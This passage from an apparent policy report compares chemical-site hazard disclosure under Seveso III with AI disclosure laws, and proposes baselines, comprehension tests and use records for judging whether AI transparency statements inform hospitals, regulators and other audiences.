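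Neighbours seem to have played a smaller part than investors. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer (2003) found that the inventory had virtually no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. Buyers may not have known about the figures, or may already have judged the factories by their smell and smoke. Walker reports that smell, noise, appearance and local contacts influenced British residents' views more than information from companies did.

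The American inventory also reports quantities in pounds, which let readers rank companies. The Seveso public statement gives no such quantities, and an investor couldn't do much with a list of sites that all store "acutely toxic" substances. The inventory is therefore good evidence that comparable numbers can put pressure on companies, but much weaker evidence that a statement written in words can.

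### Giving people a decision to influence

Information is more useful to people who have a decision to make. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil stress that it should reach them as part of their ordinary routines. Los Angeles County has graded restaurants for hygiene since 1998, and the grade hangs in the window, where customers choose whether to go in. People who live near a chemical plant rarely have such a choice unless they move house.

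Article 15 of Seveso III, reproduced in the Joint Research Centre's discussion paper, lets the public comment on some decisions about hazardous sites. Suppose a company wants to double its chlorine stock to 30 tonnes, and the authority treats this as a significant change that affects planning around the site. Public notices must tell residents early on who will decide, when and how to comment, and where to find the relevant documents. The authority must take the comments into account before it decides, then publish its reasons and explain what it did with the comments. Article 12 also lets the public comment on emergency plans for the surrounding area, but it doesn't specify how much of a plan they may see.

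Under Article 23, members of the public concerned can challenge decisions on these projects, as well as refusals to release documents, in a court or another review body. This gives authorities a reason to answer comments properly.

France also has permanent bodies for this purpose, called site-monitoring commissions. The prefect appoints members from the state, local councils, residents and environmental groups, the operators and their employees. The commission follows what happens at the site and gives an opinion on the plan to limit risks around it. Such plans can restrict new building, require changes to existing homes or lead to expropriation, so members have a strong reason to read what the company tells them. These few dozen well-informed members can ask a company why it hasn't kept a promise, though they are too few to teach a whole city what the siren means.

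Participation procedures also fail when people do not know how to use them. In the Czech survey, 26 per cent of respondents were interested in taking part in decisions about chemical companies, but only 16 per cent of that group, or about 4 per cent of the whole sample, thought they knew how. The British residents in Walker's study supported the right to participate, but few felt able or motivated to use it. Notices of planning decisions therefore need testing as much as safety leaflets do.

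None of the four AI regimes requires a developer or an authority to consult the public before a model goes on sale. California's transparency report can appear as late as the day of release, after the company has made its decision. A reader who thinks the safeguards are too weak has no draft permit to comment on and no decision to challenge in court. They can complain to a regulator or a newspaper, or stop using the product. Residents can sometimes contest a data centre through planning law, but that procedure covers the building and its use of land, electricity and water, and won't change which models run inside.

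Evaluators should look for effects of disclosure in the decisions some organisations make about AI, such as whether a hospital buys a system built on the model or whether a legislature tightens the law. They should also look at any further disclosure rules that New York's new office may write, since agencies normally invite comments on draft rules.

### What researchers measure for AI

The best-known measurement of AI disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and how customers use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some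 of the fall may be due to new indicators and the inclusion of several companies for the first time.

The index is roughly the AI equivalent of the 96 per cent figure for Seveso sites, though independent researchers compile it and ask for far more detail. It measures whether information is available for someone to notice. That is a condition for the first link, but the index doesn't test any of the links themselves. The invented developer could score 100 even if no hospital had read its documents. It could also tell hospitals exactly what they needed to know and still score badly for hiding its training data. AIAL's count of missing training-data summaries has the same limit.

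The evidence on the later links consists of some individual cases. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers reached the fourth link, although OpenAI responded with a denial. It took a specialist reader to make that complaint, so the case doesn't show what a water company or an ordinary customer gets from the same documents.

### Testing a disclosure duty for AI

Lawmakers could build an evaluation into an AI disclosure law from the start. It would need a baseline, a comprehension test and a record of what particular audiences do with the information. The regulator or a university should run it, because a developer testing its own disclosure could choose easy questions.

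Researchers should measure a baseline before the duty takes effect. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University did something similar for chemical plants. It surveyed Americans by telephone about what they knew of nearby plants and how much they trusted them, so that later surveys could measure progress. For AI, researchers could ask hospital security managers which attacks they expect current models to make easier and when they last practised working without computers.

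Researchers have less than a month to collect a baseline before New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. They have a year before Illinois begins requiring frameworks and audits in January 2028, but developers already publish frameworks because of California's law. A baseline in Illinois could therefore help measure only the effect of the new audit reports. Researchers also could not use another state for comparison, because anyone can read the reports online.

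**The comprehension test** is cheaper and doesn't have to wait for a law. Researchers would give people one of two versions of a public hazard statement at random and then ask questions about it. If 25 per cent of readers understood the first version and 35 per cent the second, about 330 readers for each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. For the invented developer, the questions might include:

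- Could someone use the version on general sale to attack a hospital's computers?
- Testers got past the safeguards in 2 of 40 attempts. Does that mean attackers will usually fail if they keep trying?
- One company rates its model "Critical" for cyber capability, and another rates the remaining risk from its model "low". Which model is more likely to cause harm?

The correct answer to the last question is that the ratings don't provide this information. If most readers chose the "Critical" model instead, the regulator would have good evidence for requiring separate entries for capability and expected harm.

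British regulators missed a similar opportunity when they drafted plain-language summaries for nine chemical sites. Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues report in *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* that it was hard to describe harm accurately without alarming people. The regulators also saw advantages in replacing names such as "piperidine" with general terms such as "toxic", because most people wouldn't recognise the names, but anyone who wants to look up a chemical needs its name. Operators and government reviewed the drafts, and security restrictions kept them from circulating more widely. The regulators had also written a summary for an invented company, which they could circulate freely. Showing it with chemical names to a few hundred residents, and with general terms to a few hundred others, would have given them evidence on which to use.

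The test needs a pass mark set in advance. Řeháček and colleagues chose 50 per cent for most of their measures before they began. Any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it early stops people from redefining success once they have seen the results. A developer whose statement failed would have to rewrite it and test it again. Researchers should also change the questions each time, or developers would learn to tailor their statements to them.

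The record of use would track how the audiences named in the law use the disclosures. It is better to ask each organisation, six months after it receives a notice, what it did differently, and to check a sample of the answers. Web page visits are a poor measure because a visitor could be a worried hospital manager, a student or an automated program.

| Audience | Decision the information could change | Evidence of use |
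|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and utilities | When to practise working without computers | Date and result of the last exercise |
| DNA-synthesis firms | Which orders need extra checks | Changes to screening rules |
| Businesses building on the model | Whether to upgrade, and what the model may do | Delayed upgrades or new limits |
| Legislators and regulators | Whether to change the law or investigate | Hearings, rules or inquiries that cite the statement |
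| Journalists and researchers | Which claims to examine | Errors that the developer then corrected |

A hospital might have planned its exercise anyway, so these answers would still need a comparison group. If an authority couldn't send every notice at once, it could choose the order at random and compare hospitals that had received a notice with those still waiting. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing used a related method, comparing firms with and without early access to Claude Mythos Preview. An authority could do this with routine notices, but it should never delay an urgent warning for an experiment.

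To find out whether outside criticism led a developer to change anything, investigators need a record from the developer. Article 15 of Seveso III requires authorities to explain how they took the public's comments into account, and an AI law could require the same of developers. Each developer would keep a change log listing substantial outside criticisms, what it changed in response, and why it rejected the rest. An investigator could then ask the critics whether the log is complete.
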